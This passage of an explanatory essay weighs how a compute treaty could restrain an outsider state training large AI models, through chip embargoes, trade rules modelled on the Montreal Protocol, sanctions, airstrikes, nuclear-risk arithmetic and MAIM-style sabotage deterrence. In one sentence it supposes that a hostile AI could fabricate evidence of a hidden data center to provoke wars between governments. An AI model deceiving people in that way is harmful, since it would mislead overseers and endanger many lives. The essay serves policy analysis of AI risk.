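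Smuggling is another weakness. In 2025, researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000. Even 10,000 chips would fill State N's data center. A treaty that tracked every new chip would make smuggling harder, but State N would need only a tiny share of the world's supply.

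Better algorithms would reduce that share further. The table assumes they keep improving threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite. It shows how long State N would take to train a model as capable as the one it now plans, if the embargo left it with fewer chips.

| Chips State N can get | Time needed today | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 9 hours |
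| 1,000 | 289 days | 32 days | 4 days |
| 100 | 8 years | 11 months | 36 days |

After two years, State N could use roughly 1,000 chips to do what now takes 10,000, and foreign intelligence services might not find a cluster that small.

The table probably overstates the problem. Algorithms improved at this rate while thousands of researchers could test ideas on enormous clusters, and the treaty would restrict that research. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks a state short of chips would need many years to cancel out the members' advantage. State N would also be catching up with models that have so far been harmless. If the danger begins only with much larger training runs, an embargo would work for longer. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs and cites estimates that training could require millions of chips by 2030, which is more than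 any smuggler could supply unnoticed.

Chip denial would probably work against a country that starts with little hardware, provided China takes part and governments begin early. It would fail against a country that already has a large stock of chips or makes its own. It could also fail against almost any country if researchers found a way to train dangerous models on a few hundred chips. In that case, bombing large data centers would not help much either.

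### The Montreal Protocol's trade rules

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is the best example of this kind of pressure. Its drafters faced a problem much like the one State N poses. A country that stayed out could have kept making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators and spray cans, and taken over the business that members gave up.

Article 4 of the protocol dealt with this by restricting trade. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-parties. From 1993 they could not export CFCs to them either, and most members also stopped buying non-parties' refrigerators and air conditioners that contained CFCs. A non-party could avoid the bans if it submitted data showing that it was keeping to the limits and the members agreed that it was. MIRI's draft has no such exemption. If it had one, State N could buy chips by accepting the limit and the inspections, even if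 it objected to the treaty's council.

The rules gave exporters a strong reason to want their governments to join the protocol. South Korea, which had been expanding its own CFC production, joined in 1992, partly to protect its exports. Taiwan, which could not join, followed the limits anyway for the same reason. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Governments have phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals the protocol controls, and in 2023 a UN-backed scientific panel expected the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

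Trade bans were only part of the reason countries joined the Montreal Protocol. Scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, chemical companies could sell substitutes, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. A refrigerator that uses a substitute keeps food just as cold, but a country that gives up large training runs has to accept weaker AI, so State N would have more to gain by staying outside a compute treaty than South Korea had by staying outside the Montreal Protocol.

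The protocol also survived some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply without any threat of force. The ozone layer could tolerate a few years of illegal production, but people who fear ASI think a single unnoticed project could be fatal, so a system that usually works cannot satisfy them. Their concern is mainly a reason to start an embargo early and inspect carefully, and it does not show that bombing would stop the projects inspectors missed.

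### Sanctions and offers of computing

The members could also put pressure on State N's wider economy. The economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined about 200 uses of sanctions in the twentieth century and judged about a third of them at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape thought this estimate was far too high, because other causes, including force, explained many of the successes. But studies of sanctions also miss some successes, because they leave out governments that gave in to the threat of sanctions. Severe sanctions on North Korea did not stop it from building nuclear weapons.

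Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions worked more often when the demand was modest. The members would therefore do better to ask State N to pause and admit inspectors than to demand that it give up advanced AI.

Computing power is the most natural thing to offer in return. State N's run uses about seven million chip-hours. At $2.50 an hour, roughly what a company paid to rent an H100 in 2025, the members could provide that much for about $17 million. State N would not be allowed to do a prohibited run on those machines, but it could use them to adapt existing models for its hospitals or its language. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for State N to hire.

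An offer like this would help distinguish a government that only wants a good translation system from one that wants its own powerful AI for prestige or military strength. It would not satisfy the second government, but it would cost much less than a war.

### What an airstrike would add

Bombing would destroy State N's machines but not necessarily its work. Engineers save copies of a model during training so that a fault does not erase weeks of computation. For a very large model, each copy takes up a few terabytes and fits on a handful of ordinary drives. If State N kept a recent copy elsewhere, it would still have a half-trained model after an attack on the fifteenth day, and could still plan to finish training it.

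The delay would then depend on how soon State N could replace its chips. If it could buy more within a year, the members would gain at most a year and face an angrier government that had learned to hide its data centers. Iraq reacted similarly to the Osirak raid. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued from Iraqi sources that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons program with much more political support. If State N could not replace its chips, the attack might end the project, but only because the embargo was working.

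Airstrikes are therefore a poor substitute for chip controls. They make the most sense when those controls have failed once and the members can be confident that the controls will not fail again. Even then, the members would first have to offer inspections, demand a pause and consider a cyber operation that would stop the run without damaging the machines. Force could be necessary if State N refused to pause and the less harmful methods had failed or would clearly take too long. This could happen, but in far fewer cases than the emergency exception in MIRI's draft covers, since any 29-day run could satisfy that exception.

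### When State N has nuclear weapons

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky imagines that North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. He would have diplomats tell North Korea that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that they will destroy the data center with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, because its leaders probably know how that would end for them. But he thinks fear of nuclear retaliation should not let North Korea break an arrangement that protects all life on Earth.

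An online critic of Yudkowsky's 2023 article called this kind of policy nuclear brinkmanship. The critic imagined Xi threatening to bomb Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantled OpenAI and banned AI research within six months, and put the chance that Washington would comply at less than 1%. American leaders would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite more ultimatums. They would probably speed up their research and hide their data centers. China would then have to back down or start a war, and the risk from AI would be no lower.

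The example is somewhat unfair to Yudkowsky's proposal. Xi's ultimatum comes from one rival and does not require China to stop its own research. North Korea would face a demand from its main enemy and its main ally together, after both had accepted the same limit, so it would have less reason to think they were simply trying to weaken it. But it would still wonder what they would demand next, and nuclear-armed governments have rarely given up anything important under threat of attack.

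The critic accepted that the policy might make sense for someone who thinks AI is almost certain to kill everyone. An illustration shows how much depends on that belief. Suppose that bombing a nuclear-armed State N carries a 5% chance of starting a war that kills 100 million people. Nobody has measured either figure, and they serve only to show the method:

5% × 100 million = 5 million expected deaths

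5 million ÷ 8.3 billion people ≈ 0.06%

On this reckoning, the attack saves more lives than it costs only if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. That sounds like a very low bar. But the relevant figure is the risk from this one run multiplied by the chance that bombing would prevent it, not the total risk from AI. If the attack had a 50% chance of preventing a disaster that would otherwise happen, the results would be:

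| Chance that this run would kill everyone | Reduction in extinction risk | Expected lives saved | Compared with 5 million expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 percentage points | 830 million | Far more |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 42 million | More |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 4 million | Slightly fewer |
| 0.01% | 0.005 points | 400,000 | Far fewer |

The answer depends on whether the risk is above or below about 0.12%, or one in 830. Yudkowsky would put it well above that if the run might produce ASI, while someone who regards State N's model as just another chatbot would put it well below. Past experience cannot settle the disagreement, because even if 75 earlier runs of similar size had each carried a 0.12% risk, there would have been a 91% chance of completing all of them safely.

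An attack on Russia would have to meet a much higher standard. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full nuclear war between Russia and the United States, and the famine after it, could kill more than five billion people. A 5% chance of such a war means 250 million expected deaths. To outweigh them, the attack would have to reduce the risk of extinction by three percentage points, so the run itself would have to carry about a 6% chance of killing everyone. If each of the 75 earlier runs had been that dangerous, the chance of completing them all safely would have been only about 1%. The members would need strong evidence that Russia's run was much more dangerous than the earlier ones.

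### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation compares bombing with doing nothing, although the members would have other choices. Suppose the run has a 0.5% chance of killing everyone. An attack that would prevent the disaster half the time would save about 21 million expected lives, which exceeds the 5 million expected deaths it would cause. But if negotiating a pause would succeed 40% of the time with no risk of war, the attack would be only ten percentage points more likely to prevent the disaster. It would save about 4 million more expected lives than negotiation but cause 5 million expected deaths, so negotiating would be better.

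It also treats a war and an AI disaster as separate dangers, but a country at war with a nuclear power would be tempted to lift its own limits on AI, and the treaty might collapse. The 2023 critic suggested that an existing hostile AI could also spread false evidence of a hidden data center to make governments attack one another. Counting these risks would raise the standard the attack has to meet. Some philosophers would lower it instead, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later.

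Many people reject this way of reasoning altogether. When billions of lives are at stake, a tiny probability can seem to justify almost anything. State N could run the same calculation and conclude that it should attack the members' supervised projects first. A government that starts a war is also responsible for the people it kills in a way that it is not for an accident in someone else's laboratory. The 2023 critic thought it would be wrong to bomb Uganda for training an AI to find a cure for a disease, even if other countries tried to make up for the loss in other ways.

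The arithmetic is still a useful check on people who invoke extinction to end the argument, because it requires them to estimate how dangerous this particular run is, how likely an attack is to stop it, and how much better an attack is than the next best option. A government that cannot give a defensible range for those numbers should not risk a nuclear war. If even cautious estimates were far above the threshold, refusing to consider force would also be hard to defend.

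### Whether the members would follow through

A threat might make an attack unnecessary, but only if State N believes it. Soon after *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* appeared in 2026, another online critic argued that State N would not believe such a threat. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022, and no country sent its army to stop it. The critic thought governments usually announce a firm commitment, retreat partway and call the result a success.

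The critic also argued that treaties restrain only countries that are not strongly tempted to break them. North Korea signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs anyway. The temptation would be greater with AI, because leaders who expect to win everything by building the first ASI will not be deterred by a danger they don't believe in. A treaty might stop only the careful companies and leave the race to governments that cheat.

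Readers replied that North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon about two decades after joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty may have delayed the test. They added that Ukraine had received enormous amounts of weapons and money even though nobody thought its war threatened the whole human race. They argued that leaders would act differently if they came to believe that ASI posed such a threat.

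The Ukrainian example proves less than the critic claims. In 1994 the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. They did not promise to fight for it, so when Russia broke its word, they had no military threat to carry out. The critic's point about belief is stronger. The members would bomb a nuclear-armed country only if they thought its run was dangerous enough to justify the risk of war, and State N could guess this. A threat to bomb from a government that privately put the danger at 0.01% would be a bluff.

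Yudkowsky relies on plain language to prevent such misjudgments. He mentions the view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook the polite wording of British warnings for weakness. But Britain had announced its guarantee to Poland in Parliament in March 1939, and Hitler doubted it largely because Britain had given way over Czechoslovakia at Munich six months earlier. Clear words would help the members only if they had already enforced their lesser penalties consistently.

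Members might also disagree about who should take the risk. MIRI's draft lets any member attack, so each could wait for another to do it. An attack on North Korea would put South Korea and Japan in much more danger of retaliation than most other members, yet neither would have a seat on the draft's initial council. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also recognizes that members might abandon the treaty and join the race themselves if they were not certain they could stop an outsider.

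### Sabotage without a treaty

State N's data center might be at risk even without a compute treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that powerful states were already moving toward a standoff that the three called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In their account, a state considering using superintelligence to dominate the others would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with airstrikes. This fear would deter it from trying, much as fear of retaliation deters a nuclear attack. They wanted governments to make the standoff safer by agreeing on clear steps of escalation, opening data centers to some observation and building them far from cities.

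*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, breaks the argument into three claims and reviews the reasons to doubt each. Much depends on whether rivals would notice the decisive project in time. A training run that leads to ASI may look like any other, whereas a nuclear missile launch is unmistakable. A nervous government might therefore attack too early or discover the project too late.

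MAIM does not rest on anyone's consent, and it gives nobody legal authority over outsiders. It would also threaten different countries than the treaty does, because rivals would worry mainly about the leading projects, most of them American or Chinese, and would probably ignore State N's. The treaty makes State N a target for a training run of a size that several companies had already completed by 2025.

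In August 2026, the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, by former White House official Jacob Stokes, brought this kind of thinking close to practical planning. Its published summary does not mention bombing. Besides the exercise on intervening against China, CNAS recommends diplomatic channels with Beijing and preparations to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. That last recommendation reflects Stokes's aim of keeping the United States from falling behind, whereas supporters of a compute treaty want nobody to build ASI.

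Stokes suggested that a state behind in the race could sabotage its rival's AGI, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He also discussed striking the data centers that train and run Chinese AGI, including before China had achieved it, according to The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes him as calling this option the most dangerous and the most likely to end in war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called it the height of recklessness to attack data centers over how China might use them.

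Chinese commentators took the idea seriously. Hu Xijin, former editor of the state-run *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat an attack on its AI data centers as a declaration of war. According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), he wanted China to retaliate against American bases and data centers in the region and targets in the United States. He also urged China to keep building up its nuclear forces, and said his aim was to deter war. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the nationalist Shanghai news site Guancha, acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy but argued that even discussing such attacks poisons relations.

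Hu speaks only for himself, and the actual Chinese government might respond more cautiously. Still, his answer shows a problem with announcing threats in advance. Yudkowsky wants the allies to make their threat so clear that no outsider misjudges it. But if an outsider announces its retaliation just as clearly, neither side can back down without losing credibility.

### Whether a treaty makes strikes likelier

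A treaty led by the United States and China would probably make the worst kind of attack less likely. Each would have inspectors in the other's data centers and would no longer have to guess how close its rival was to ASI. Neither would need the plans that Stokes recommends unless it suspected cheating. A common embargo would also leave fewer outsiders with enough chips to cause concern.

For a small outsider, the effect could be the opposite. Today nobody would consider bombing State N over a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI's draft would treat the same run as presumed evidence of an attempt to build ASI, promise the attacker that other members would not retaliate, and put the members' credibility at risk if they did nothing. Setting a higher compute limit for force than for inspections would reduce this danger, as would requiring evidence about the particular run. The members could also leave force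 out of the treaty and rely on chip controls. They would lose an explicit threat, but State N would still know that a frightened great power might use force.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States instead discourage conflict by making its AI industry resilient, an approach that draws on what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A rival has less reason to attack if it cannot do decisive damage. But if every country protected its data centers this way, the members of a compute treaty would find it harder to stop State N, and the mutual vulnerability that MAIM depends on would disappear.

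If a compute treaty broke down, it could also make an attack more effective. Members would have told one another where all their large clusters were, and a great power that left would still have that list. India and Pakistan have managed a similar risk since their 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, under which they exchange lists of the covered sites every January. Members of a compute treaty could make the same promise about data centers under inspection and extend it to any non-member that declared its own data centers.
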